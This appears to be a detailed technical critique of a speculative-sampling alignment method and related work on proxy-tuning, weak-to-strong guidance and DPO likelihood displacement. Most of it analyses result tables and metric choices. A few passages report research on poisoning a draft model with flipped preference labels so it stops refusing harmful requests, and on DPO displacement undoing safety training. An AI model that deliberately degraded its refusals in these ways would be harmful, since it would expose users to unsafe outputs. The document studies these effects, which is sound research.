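| Target alone | 5.63 (6.5) | 3.21 (5.5) | 3.13 (9.5) |
| Best-of-N | 6.37 (58.0) | 3.28 (22.7) | 3.49 (69.4) |
| TreeBoN | 6.44 (48.1) | 3.27 (25.6) | 3.61 (69.4) |
| CARDS | 6.41 (45.7) | 2.93 (12.9) | 3.35 (50.1) |
| Standard speculative sampling | 5.74 (7.6) | 2.00 (3.1) | 3.85 (14.9) |
| SSS | 6.14 (10.7) | 3.88 (7.8) | 4.06 (13.6) |

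SSS raised gold reward by 0.51, 0.67 and 0.93, and scored highest on both OPT targets. On Llama-3-8B, all three reward-model methods scored higher than SSS but took more than four times as long.

The paper's speedups of 5.4, 2.9 and 5.1 times are relative to best-of-N. SSS was 42% to 65% slower than the target alone, partly because the new acceptance rule did little for speed on the OPT models. Under the standard rule, tuning the drafts had cut their acceptance rates to 0.08 and 0.13. If tokens pass the check independently, a 128-token response would take about 118 and 111 target runs at those rates, and SSS took 115 and 112.5. The implementation probably adds overhead, since standard speculative sampling was also slower than the target alone on two of the three pairs.

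The baselines on OPT-6.7B were weak. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues gave them reward models the same size as the drafts, roughly 125 million parameters, and using one to choose among five responses gained only 0.07. This suggests that a model this small is more useful as a draft model than as a reward model. It doesn't show that SSS beats best-of-N with a good reward model, which would be practical to run because it scores each finished response only once.

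### Standard speculative sampling as a noise check

Standard speculative sampling should have scored the same as the target alone, but the measured differences were +0.11, −1.21 and +0.72. Their typical size (root mean square) is 0.82, while the average gain from SSS is 0.70. If errors of this size affected each pair independently, the average gain would be about 1.5 standard errors above zero, which is weak evidence of a real gain at best.

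The Llama-3-8B gain changes least with the choice of baseline. It falls from 0.51 to 0.40 when the baseline is standard speculative sampling instead of the target model alone. The same change reduces the OPT-13B gain from 0.93 to 0.21 and increases the OPT-6.7B gain from 0.67 to 1.88.

Chance could explain the discrepancies if the test set was small, but the paper gives neither the number of prompts nor a standard error. If scores for individual responses had a standard deviation of 3, a comparison on 100 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.42, and a gap of 1.21 would be surprising. With 30 prompts, the standard error would be 0.77, and the same gap would not be surprising.

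Hardware rounding seems unlikely to explain a change of more than a point in an average. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 2,859 pairs of outputs from targets with and without a draft model. Rounding changed the text in 267 pairs (9.34%), but only 10 of those changes altered how a classifier scored the response for safety. The tests used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so they don't cover a temperature of 0.8.

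The numbers of target runs suggest a problem with the set-up, because no single draft type and round length fits the results for both models. On OPT-13B, an untuned draft with an acceptance rate of 0.42 would produce at least 1.42 tokens per run, so 128 tokens would take at most 90 runs. Li and colleagues report 108.5, which is close to the 111 expected with the tuned draft. On OPT-6.7B they report 41.7 runs, or about three tokens per run, whereas independent acceptance at 0.33 would need at least 86 runs. The reported 41.7 would make sense if each round drafted six tokens and 0.33 were the share of all drafted tokens that were accepted, with those discarded after a rejection counted in the total. But then the tuned draft would have needed only about 72 runs on OPT-13B.

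The low score might also be because the responses on OPT-6.7B ended early, after about 60 tokens, while the target alone ran to the limit every time. A faulty check that let the draft's text through would not explain either of the two odd results, 2.00 and 3.85, because the OPT drafts scored between 3.18 and 3.59 on their own.

### What the exponent test suggests about the draft

On OPT-13B, the best value of γ, the exponent on the tuned draft's probability in the replacement step, was below 0.5, whereas the theoretical value is 1. The choice of γ matters a great deal for this pair of models because the replacement step produces roughly seven in eight tokens (112.5 target runs for 128 tokens).

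The draft may be overconfident. With γ = 1, a token with probability 0.5 under the tuned draft gets 100 times the weight of a token with probability 0.005, other things being equal. With γ = 0.5, it gets 10 times the weight. If γ = 0.5 works better, the 350-million-parameter draft's probabilities are probably too extreme for the tokens that are likely under the target. That would be evidence against the assumption that the draft is the exact optimum for its own reference model.

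However, γ does more than weaken the preferences. With γ = 1, the weight of a replacement token equals the preference ratio (tuned draft / SFT draft) times the amount by which the target's probability exceeds the SFT draft's. A lower γ adds a factor that favors tokens to which the draft gives low probability, regardless of whether preference tuning caused it. The gain could therefore come from relying less on a small model's estimates of fluency. Applying the exponent to the whole ratio would isolate the preferences. Zhou and colleagues did this with emulated fine-tuning, trying strengths from a quarter of the normal preference shift to four times it, and four times worked best for positive film reviews. So small models' preferences don't always need weakening. The γ result also comes from only one model pair, the one on which the control was off by 0.72.

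### Comparisons with large models that were really tuned

Proxy-tuning, unlike SSS, has been compared with direct tuning of the large model. It takes the difference between the raw scores of a small tuned model and its pretrained version, and adds it to the large model's raw scores. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) used the chat and pretrained versions of Llama 2 7B to steer the pretrained Llama 2 70B, then compared the result with Llama 2 70B Chat, which Meta had tuned directly.

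| Test | 70B untuned | 7B tuned, alone | 70B steered | 70B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, win rate on open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM, accuracy on arithmetic word problems | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, % toxic (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, % informative and true | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

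Liu and colleagues report that steering closed 88.1% of the gap between the untuned and tuned 70B models on average. This figure overstates how much steering adds, because the pretrained 70B model is so bad at following instructions that the small chat model alone would close about 76% of the gap by the same calculation. If the small tuned model is used as a more demanding baseline, steering closes 70% of the gap to the large tuned model on AlpacaFarm, 31% on the word problems and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. On the word problems, the steered 70B model was about as accurate as the directly tuned 13B model, which scored 32.4.

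A prediction error also counts as a success in the average. On the open-ended TruthfulQA questions, the steered model did better than the directly tuned one, so it closed more than 100% of the gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage a model's knowledge and that steering preserves it. If so, steering is better for preserving knowledge, but the steered model doesn't accurately show what tuning would do to the large model.

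How close steering comes to direct tuning depends on what the tuning teaches. For trivia questions, Liu and colleagues trained a 7B model that scored 55.8. The 70B model steered with it scored 62.7, almost level with the 63.1 of a directly tuned 70B model. Tuning here mostly teaches the answer format, and the large model already knows more facts. For Python programming, the small tuned model solved 68.9% of one set of problems, the steered 70B model 70.7% and the directly tuned 70B model 89.2%. On a second set, the steered 70B model solved 50.6%, less than the 53.6% the small tuned model solved alone. A large model learns things from code training that a small one doesn't, so the difference between the small tuned and untuned models can't supply them.

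Mitchell and colleagues measured emulated fine-tuning on the more demanding scale, where the small tuned model scores 0 and the large tuned model scores 1. They averaged over the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families and two sets of 256 prompts, one of everyday requests and one of factual questions. The steered models achieved nearly 70% of the gain in factuality. The gain in helpfulness was smaller but fairly consistent, and the paper charts it without giving a number.

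Mitchell and colleagues explain the difference by saying that pretraining a larger model adds knowledge and tuning a larger model adds helpfulness. The steered model has full access to the large model's knowledge but only the small model's tuning. When they instead applied a large model's tuning to a small pretrained model, helpfulness improved more than factuality, which supports this explanation.

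GPT-4 judged both factuality and helpfulness. It agreed with human annotators about whether a response contained any factual error only 61% of the time, but when the researchers examined 30 of the disagreements, they judged GPT-4 correct in 77% of them. They didn't run a similar check on helpfulness. They had no tuned 65B model for Llama 1 and compared with a tuned 33B model instead, so the scale for that family does not end at the true aligned target.

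In all these experiments the small reference model is a pretrained one, so the results reflect everything learned after pretraining, not just preferences. *GenARM* (2024) comes closer to isolating preferences because its large model, Tulu 2 70B, had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Steering this fine-tuned model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that scores one token at a time recovered more than 70% of the difference in win rate between the fine-tuned model and its DPO-tuned version. However, the reward model was 14 to 56 times the size of Li and colleagues' draft models, and matching a win rate is easier than matching a distribution.

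Zhou and colleagues tested a guide about as small as those drafts. They tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on preference labels from a gold reward model and used it to search over the output of models with up to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over three random seeds, the guided models summarized Reddit posts nearly as well as large models tuned directly on the same data. A very small model can therefore be enough for a narrow task with consistent labels. HH-RLHF covers a much wider range of requests, and its labels come from people who often disagree.

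### Weak guides and stronger targets

Weak-to-strong search can also improve models that are already well tuned. Zhou and colleagues used two off-the-shelf pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Tulu, to guide five instruction-tuned models, most of them stronger than the guides. They tested the results on the 805 instructions of AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-Turbo compares each response with its own and the win rate is corrected for response length. Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate rose from 34.4% to 37.9% with Zephyr as the guide and to 39.1% with Tulu, although Zephyr alone won only 13.2% of comparisons and Tulu 9.5%. A gain of 3.5 points on 805 prompts could be partly luck, but the win rate rose in all ten combinations of guide and target, by 2.9 to 4.7 points.

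Some of this gain comes from generating several responses. When the large model wrote four complete answers and the small pair picked the best, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 36.6% with Zephyr and 36.0% with Tulu. Emulated fine-tuning did much worse on Llama-2-70B-chat, which shares the guides' vocabulary. Even at the best of several strengths, its win rate went from 16.2% to 15.5% with Zephyr and 16.6% with Tulu. Zhou and colleagues describe this as interpolating between the weak and the strong model. Search avoids the problem because the large model writes every word and the small pair only ranks the continuations.

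The guides' own scores were a poor indication of how much they would help the large models. DPO had raised Zephyr's length-corrected win rate from 7.5% to 13.2%, but Tulu's only from 9.0% to 9.5%. Yet the two improved the large models by similar amounts, and Tulu produced the largest gain.

None of this tests whether the guides predict the aligned target. On this benchmark, Zhou and colleagues left out direct tuning because they couldn't reproduce the guides' training on the large models.

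### What passes from the small model to the large one

More recent work helps explain how a weak model can have information that is useful to a strong one. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tuned 3-billion-parameter models with DPO and used them to generate training data for models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The decoding rule favored tokens that DPO had made more likely, which partly canceled habits the tuned and untuned small models shared. The resulting responses beat the tuned model's ordinary responses, and the larger models trained on them gained about 16.5% on average over their starting point. So text that emphasizes the shift from preference tuning can be better training data than the tuned model's ordinary text. But more emphasis didn't keep helping, because the score from a separate reward model had already reached a high level about halfway through the increase,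 while implicit reward continued to rise.

The shift may also need to be right on only a few tokens. *RAST* (2025) examined models trained on reasoning with reinforcement learning and found that, at every size tested, the versions without that training predicted over 95% of the same tokens. If preference tuning is similar, most of a draft's tokens are weak evidence of how well it steers the large model. Two drafts could agree with the aligned target equally often but differ on the few tokens that determine whether an answer is good.

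A small model can also predict a large model's behavior without being good at the task. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which studies how training data affects models of different sizes, found that small models' losses on two multiple-choice benchmarks correlated highly with large models' losses, even though the small models' answers were no better than guesses. That fits the Tulu result, but the correlation was found across changes in training data and may not hold for shifts caused by preference tuning.

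Models from one family also tend to fail in similar ways. *CRITICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label the mistakes that Qwen and Llama models made on math problems. The relative frequency of the 20 most common kinds of mistake stayed much the same from Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model to its 72-billion-parameter one, and three small models pooled matched the large one better than any of them did alone. This makes a draft from the target's own family attractive as a predictor, and suggests that averaging several drafts might be better still. However, a draft that makes the same kinds of mistake as its target is unlikely to correct them.

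Whether the draft's values affect the final text depends on the acceptance rule. Kadadekar trained a 1-billion-parameter draft on HH-RLHF with the labels flipped, so that it preferred harmful responses. On its own, the draft's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 93% to 2%. When it was paired with an unchanged 3-billion-parameter target under greedy decoding, all 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical to those from the same target with the ordinary draft. *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied rules that accept more draft tokens to gain speed. Under those rules, the draft's behavior did affect the final text, and resistance to attacks fell faster than performance on coding and math.

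Zhang and colleagues trace most of that damage to the first few tokens, which steer a response toward refusing or complying. SSS deliberately lets the draft's preferences affect the whole response, including those first tokens. The draft could therefore make the output much safer or much less safe by changing very few tokens, depending on how well it is tuned, because the modified check no longer restores the target's own behavior.

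## Did the measures agree when draft models were compared?

The measures mostly did not agree when Li and colleagues compared nine draft models in an appendix. Choosing a draft by likelihood or by implicit reward accuracy picked the one with the best gold reward no more often than random guessing would. Gold reward is also a poor guide for choosing a draft. For both OPT drafts, the SFT version had the highest gold reward, but using an SFT draft as the "tuned" model in SSS leaves the large model's output unchanged.

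### The nine drafts

The comparison covers three small draft models: Qwama-0.5B for Llama-3-8B, and OPT-125M and OPT-350M for the two OPT targets. Li and colleagues scored each one before training it themselves, after SFT on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, and after DPO.

| Draft | Likelihood, chosen | Likelihood, rejected | Likelihood, generated | Implicit reward accuracy | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
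| Qwama-0.5B pretrained | 0.3448 | 0.3314 | 0.5402 | 0.42 | 4.29 |
| Qwama-0.5B SFT | 0.4973 | 0.4607 | 0.6314 | 0.43 | 3.49 |
| Qwama-0.5B DPO | 0.5428 | 0.4984 | 0.6809 | 0.43 | 3.75 |
| OPT-125M pretrained | 0.3071 | 0.3003 | 0.6156 | 0.59 | 3.46 |
| OPT-125M SFT | 0.3542 | 0.3546 | 0.6282 | 0.57 | 3.55 |
| OPT-125M DPO | 0.3944 | 0.3999 | 0.6285 | 0.54 | 3.18 |
| OPT-350M pretrained | 0.3307 | 0.3226 | 0.6174 | 0.58 | 3.35 |
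| OPT-350M SFT | 0.3875 | 0.3881 | 0.6343 | 0.55 | 3.59 |
| OPT-350M DPO | 0.3251 | 0.3139 | 0.5622 | 0.62 | 3.45 |

The three likelihoods rank the versions of each model identically, so they are interchangeable for choosing a draft. Implicit reward accuracy reverses this ranking on both OPT models. Gold reward matches neither likelihood nor implicit reward accuracy. Across the nine possible pairs of versions of the same model, likelihood agrees with gold reward on four, while implicit reward accuracy agrees on three, disagrees on five and has one tie.

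The next table shows which version each rule would select, with the gold reward lost relative to the best version in brackets.

| Rule | Qwama-0.5B | OPT-125M | OPT-350M | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chosen likelihood | DPO (0.54) | DPO (0.37) | SFT (0) | 0.30 |
| Highest generated likelihood | DPO (0.54) | DPO (0.37) | SFT (0) | 0.30 |
| Lowest rejected likelihood | Pretrained (0) | Pretrained (0.09) | DPO (0.14) | 0.08 |
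| Largest gap, chosen minus rejected | DPO (0.54) | Pretrained (0.09) | DPO (0.14) | 0.26 |
| Highest implicit reward accuracy | DPO or SFT (0.54 or 0.80) | Pretrained (0.09) | DPO (0.14) | 0.26 or 0.34 |
| Always DPO | DPO (0.54) | DPO (0.37) | DPO (0.14) | 0.35 |
| Random choice | (0.45) | (0.15) | (0.13) | 0.24 |

Only the rule of choosing the draft with the lowest rejected likelihood does better than chance, and it's hard to take seriously. Because the likelihoods all rank the drafts the same way, this rule also selects the draft that gives the lowest probability to the chosen responses, and it would rate a model with random weights highly.

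Li and colleagues conclude that "no single metric fully captures alignment quality", and their results support this. They also write that DPO "consistently delivers the best trade-off", but the table gives that claim much less support. DPO never has the highest gold reward. On OPT-125M it has the lowest gold reward and the lowest implicit reward accuracy, and on OPT-350M it has the lowest likelihoods. The paper doesn't say how much each measure should count in the trade-off, so readers can't check the claim.

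Their description of the pretrained models is also only partly right. They say these models tend to have higher implicit reward accuracy, especially for the two OPT drafts, but often lower gold rewards. The pretrained version has the highest accuracy only for OPT-125M and the lowest gold reward only for OPT-350M.

### Why the best-scoring draft can add nothing

Someone choosing by gold reward would pick the SFT version of each OPT draft. The tuned draft and its SFT reference would then be the same model, so there would be no preference shift, and SSS would reduce to ordinary speculative sampling, which leaves the target's distribution unchanged.

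The SFT drafts' own scores of 3.55 and 3.59 therefore don't carry over at all. The DPO drafts scored lower on their own but have a shift to transfer.

For example, suppose a target gives even odds to a good response and a bad one. An SFT draft that writes the good response 80% of the time leaves those odds even, because it has no shift to transfer. A much weaker draft whose chance of writing the good response rose from 10% to 30% during preference tuning has multiplied its odds by about 3.9. Applying that ratio to the target's odds raises its chance of writing the good response from 50% to 79%.

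The pretrained version of Qwama has the highest gold reward of all nine drafts, but it isn't obviously useful either. If it also serves as the reference, there is again no shift. If the SFT version remains the reference, the ratio is pretrained / SFT, which steers the target away from what the draft learned from SFT. That might raise the gold reward, since SFT lowered Qwama's score by 0.80, but Li and colleagues didn't report testing this.

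An SFT draft can steer the target if the reference is the pretrained model, as in emulated fine-tuning. The ratio of draft to reference then transfers what the draft learned from imitating chosen responses, but nothing from comparing them with rejected ones.

It would be more natural to use the gold rewards to measure how much each draft improved between SFT and DPO. Qwama improved by 0.26, while OPT-125M got worse by 0.37 and OPT-350M by 0.14. Yet SSS raised the target's score by 0.51 with Qwama, 0.67 with OPT-125M and 0.93 with OPT-350M. The gain was smallest with Qwama, the only draft that DPO had improved. Three pairs with different targets can't establish a pattern, especially when the control runs were so erratic and Llama-3-8B started from a much higher score. But they don't support the idea that a draft must itself improve to help the target.

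A draft can get worse even when its shift helps the target. Suppose DPO makes both good and garbled responses more likely. A small model writes garbled text fairly often, so the second change makes it worse. A large model almost never does, so multiplying its tiny probability of garbled text by four makes little difference. The table gives an invented example with rewards of 1, 0 and −3.

| | Good | Dull | Garbled | Average reward |
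|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT draft | 0.150 | 0.800 | 0.050 | 0.00 |
| Relative change from DPO | × 3 | × 1 | × 4 | |
| DPO draft | 0.310 | 0.552 | 0.138 | −0.10 |
| Target alone | 0.300 | 0.699 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| Target with the draft's shift | 0.561 | 0.436 | 0.002 | 0.55 |

The same shift lowers the draft's average reward and nearly doubles the target's. Zhou and colleagues' experiments include a milder real case, in which DPO hardly changed the Tulu guide's own win rate but the guide still helped much larger models. The opposite can also happen, if the shift improves text that the small model writes often and the large one writes rarely.

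The result that matters for choosing a draft is therefore the gold reward of the combined system, compared with that of the target alone. Li and colleagues report this for only one draft per target, a DPO model, so their results can't show whether any of the five measures predicts it. They may well be right to prefer DPO drafts, but the reason would be that DPO creates a shift from the SFT reference, which none of the five measures captures directly.

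### What the implicit reward accuracy compares

The implicit reward accuracy column should come closest to measuring the shift, but the paper doesn't name the reference model for it. The Hugging Face training library that Li and colleagues used takes the model as it was before DPO started as the reference by default. A pretrained or SFT model that hasn't gone through DPO has no such earlier version, so the user would have to supply a reference.

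The three versions of a model also did not all use one of the three as their reference. That version would tie with itself on every comparison, so its accuracy would be 0% or 50%, depending on how the software counts ties, and no draft in the table has either value. Li and colleagues must have used some other model as the reference, different references for different versions, or no reference.

The accuracies mostly follow the likelihood of chosen responses minus that of rejected ones. On OPT-125M, this difference is 0.0068 for the pretrained version, −0.0004 for SFT and −0.0055 for DPO, and the accuracies fall in the same order, at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.54. On OPT-350M, both the difference and the accuracy are highest for DPO, then the pretrained version, then SFT. Qwama also fits the pattern, apart from the tie. This pattern would be expected if the accuracy were computed from each model's own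 probabilities with no reference, which would make it ranking accuracy. Using a single outside reference for all versions of a model could also produce it. In either case, the accuracy column wouldn't measure what the draft learned from DPO.

Qwama's scores of 0.42 and 0.43 would also be less alarming if they were ranking accuracies. If 0.43 were a true implicit reward accuracy for DPO, it would mean that training had pushed the model in the wrong direction on most pairs. But Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies of 40% to 42% for four well-known tuned models on another preference dataset, before correcting for length. They also fine-tuned several models on preferred responses and saw no significant increase, which didn't surprise them because such training contains no information about which response is better. SFT changed the accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in Li and colleagues' table.

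However, Qwama has the largest likelihood differences in favor of chosen responses but the lowest accuracies. Response length could explain this if Qwama were the only model, because a long response can have a high likelihood per token and a low probability overall. But the same long responses should also have lowered the OPT accuracies, which are all above 0.5.

The per-token likelihoods are probably arithmetic means of token probabilities. *Qwama-0.5B-Instruct*, the model page for a version of Qwama, lists a perplexity of 15.3 on Wikipedia text, which corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of 0.065. A geometric mean of 0.34 would correspond to a perplexity of 2.9, which seems too low for ordinary conversation, even if conversation is easier to predict. The arithmetic mean is higher because the many easy tokens dominate it.

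If the likelihoods are plain averages of token probabilities, they can't be converted into preference shifts. Suppose a two-token response has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second falls to 0.001. The plain average falls only from 0.50 to 0.45, but the probability of the whole response falls by a factor of 100, which SSS would reflect.

With that caution, the averages give a rough idea of what DPO did relative to the SFT version. On Qwama it raised the likelihood of chosen responses by 0.046 and of rejected ones by 0.038. On OPT-350M it lowered the likelihood of chosen responses by 0.062 and of rejected ones by 0.074. On OPT-125M it raised the likelihood of rejected responses slightly more than that of chosen ones (0.045 against 0.040), which is the opposite of what DPO is meant to do, and this draft's gold reward also fell. The 0.67 gain SSS achieved with it therefore deserves extra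 suspicion, particularly because the control for that pair was off by 1.21.

### How comparable the drafts are

The Qwama model labeled "pretrained" had probably already gone through instruction and preference tuning. The page for *qwama-0.5b-hh-rlhf-dpo-trl-v4*, from lblaoke, the account that hosts the paper's code, lists Qwama-0.5B-Instruct as the starting point for an SFT draft and then a DPO draft. This suggests where the Qwama drafts came from, but the page may not describe the exact draft in the comparison, because its settings differ from the paper's, including a learning rate of 0.001 instead of 0.00001.

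Qwama-0.5B-Instruct is a modified version of Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, which its developer, Qwen, trained with SFT and DPO. Qwama's maker replaced the vocabulary with Llama 3's so that the model could draft for Llama 3 models. The swap badly degraded the model's output, so the maker trained it further on web text and then on about 25,000 responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

This would explain why the "pretrained" Qwama did so well. It had learned to imitate a much larger tuned model. SFT on HH-RLHF then taught it to imitate a different, older set of responses, and its gold reward fell from 4.29 to 3.49. If that history is right, only the two OPT models offer a real comparison of pretraining, SFT and DPO.

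The amount of training also varied. Li and colleagues used an SFT learning rate of 0.0002 for Qwama and 0.000002 for the OPT drafts, a hundred times lower. For DPO they used 0.00001 for Qwama and 0.00005 for OPT, so the DPO learning rate was 20 times lower than the SFT rate on Qwama but 25 times higher on OPT. SFT raised the likelihood of chosen responses by 0.15 on Qwama and by about 0.05 on the OPT drafts, which fits Qwama's higher SFT learning rate. A gap between the SFT and DPO versions may therefore be due as much to these settings as to the training methods.

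Li and colleagues adjusted the settings by grid search "for better performance" but didn't say how they measured performance. If they picked the DPO settings by the gold reward of the draft alone, it is surprising that DPO never came first. If they picked them by the performance of the combined system, the DPO drafts had an advantage that doesn't appear in this comparison.

### How much of the ranking could be chance

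The gold rewards have no error bars. *Efficient Test-Time Alignment for LLMs*, the README for the paper's code (lblaoke), gives an example command that runs 300 test prompts, though the paper doesn't confirm that number. With 300 prompts and a standard deviation of 3 for individual scores, the difference between two drafts would have a standard error of about 0.24. The pretrained Qwama's leads of 0.54 and 0.80 would then probably be real. The SFT version of OPT-125M leads the DPO version by 0.37 and the pretrained version by 0.09, and for OPT-350M the leads are 0.14 and 0.24. These leads are too small to be sure which OPT version is best. Scoring the drafts on the same prompts would make the comparison somewhat more precise, depending on how strongly their scores are correlated.

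The accuracies are also close together. If they came from 300 pairs, each would have a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, about the same as the gap between the SFT and DPO versions of OPT-125M. There were also only three models to choose for, so a measure unrelated to gold reward would miss all three winners 30% of the time. Implicit reward accuracy missed all three, which is weak evidence that it is worse than guessing.

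Qwama also accounts for much of the average loss from each rule. Without it, the average loss would be 0.12 when choosing by implicit reward accuracy, 0.14 when choosing at random, and 0.19 when choosing by chosen likelihood. Always choosing SFT would lose nothing, but it would also have no effect under SSS.

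## Why can likelihood rise or fall without quality following?

Likelihood can change without quality following because DPO controls only the gap in likelihood between the two responses in a pair. Both can become less likely, and the effect on quality then depends on which other responses gain the lost probability. The likelihoods of the original pair don't show which ones do. Some fall in the likelihood of chosen responses is even expected if the draft model learned to imitate them before DPO, so a fall can accompany better or worse text.

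### Why both responses can become less likely

Lowering both log-probabilities in a preference pair by 5 does not change the DPO loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in Pythia-410M, a small open model trained on Anthropic's HH data, both log-probabilities could fall during DPO while the gap between them widened.

Lowering the rejected response's probability is also an easier way to widen the gap than raising the chosen one's. If two one-word responses each have a probability of 0.2, raising the chosen one to 0.8 adds 1.4 to the gap, while cutting the rejected one to 0.002 adds 4.6. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that once the rejected response's probability reaches zero, the loss is at its minimum whatever the chosen response's probability. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) found that late in DPO training, the implicit reward of chosen responses stopped growing while the implicit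 reward of rejected ones fell drastically. This matters most for reasoning, because making one wrong answer less likely leaves many other wrong answers available.

The usual derivation of DPO penalizes drift from the reference model over all possible responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proved that the same loss also follows from an objective that penalizes drift only on the responses in the training data. Under that objective, if some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, the optimal model gives the responses in the data at most 1/e (37%) of their original probability. A low DPO loss therefore doesn't show which objective's optimum the model is approaching.

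Pipano and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass over the data, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the original model's 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. With a modified loss designed to limit falls in chosen likelihood, the win rate stayed close to 51% throughout. But after one pass, DPO had already lowered chosen likelihood more than the modified loss had, and its win rate was no worse. This early fall was therefore harmless, and the summaries got worse only with continued training.

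### Why chosen likelihood should fall after SFT

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues argue that some fall is a normal result of starting DPO from an SFT model. Their argument uses an identity about text sampled from the reference model:

average of log [tuned(y | x) / ref(y | x)] over reference samples = −KL(ref ‖ tuned)

The KL divergence from the reference model to the tuned model is positive whenever the two differ, so any change from the reference model lowers the average log-probability of text that the reference model generates. If SFT taught the reference model to imitate the chosen responses, those responses resemble the text it generates, and their average log-probability should fall too.

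The earlier example of a dull and a good response shows that the average log-probability of the reference model's samples can fall while the model improves. Perfect tuning with β = 1 lowered the dull response's probability from 0.8 to about 0.60 and raised the good response's from 0.2 to about 0.40, which doubled the average reward. But the average change in log-probability over the reference model's samples is 0.8 × log(0.60/0.8) + 0.2 × log(0.40/0.2), or about −0.1. It is negative because the dull response was more common in those samples, so its loss outweighs the good response's gain.

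Rafailov and colleagues saw the predicted pattern when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries. After SFT, DPO lowered the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries. Without SFT, the implicit rewards of chosen summaries stayed above zero.

The prediction depends on how closely the model already imitates the chosen responses. After one short pass of SFT, a small model's own text may still differ a lot from them, and DPO may then bring it closer. That could be why DPO raised chosen likelihood in two of Li and colleagues' three draft models, although their figures may not reflect the log-probability of whole responses.

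*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives another harmless reason why a chosen response can become less likely. In its analysis of a single training step, DPO raises a response's likelihood if people prefer it more often than the model's implicit rewards predict, and lowers it if they prefer it less often. A chosen response that divides raters can therefore lose probability because the model had overestimated how often people prefer it.

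### Where the lost probability goes

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of chosen responses while the loss improves. The paper calls this benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Their simplest experiment used one prompt at a time, each containing a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with in one token. After SFT on the chosen answer, they ran DPO on a single pair. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen answer's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

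| Model | Preference taught | Probability of chosen answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also Maybe, No and Never |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also Yes and Yeah |

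The largest of the four falls in likelihood was the only harmless one, because the model still answered yes with different spacing or capitals. In the smallest fall, some probability moved to the opposite answer, so the size of a fall is a poor measure of the damage.

This happens because of how the model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the dot product of that vector with the model's internal representation of the text so far. DPO pushes this representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the chosen and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share.

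In this invented example, the first number in each token's vector represents negation and the second represents mildness. No is (3, 1), Never is (4, −1) and Yes is (−3, 1). No minus Never is (−1, 2), so one step in that direction changes No's score by −1, Never's by −6 and Yes's by +5. This widens the gap between No and Never as intended, but only Yes's score rises. Real training also changes the token vectors, which this example leaves out.

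For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the CHES score. To compute it, they sum the model's internal representations over each response, take the dot product of the two sums, and subtract the squared norm of the chosen response's sum. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs, with scores differing between groups. On the UltraFeedback dataset, the likelihood of chosen responses always fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose for the lowest-scoring pairs. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

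Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each unsafe prompt, then trained the models to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of prompts, both responses were already refusals, so most pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less. Razin and colleagues think displacement may usually be benign in general instruction following, where DPO often works well.

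Later work shows that likelihoods that move as intended don't guarantee quality either. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) found that when a DPO step lowers the probability of the rejected response, that probability can go to the chosen response or to another response the model already favored. In one of its experiments, chosen responses gained probability and rejected ones lost it, but a third response that could be wrong also gained.

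Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial filings, with an SFT term that kept the likelihood of chosen responses nearly flat. More than 96% of the growth in the preference margin came from making rejected responses less likely. Over eight runs, accuracy at extracting details from filings barely changed (−0.55 points), but accuracy fell by 3.5 points at writing tool calls and by 30 points at sorting questions into categories.

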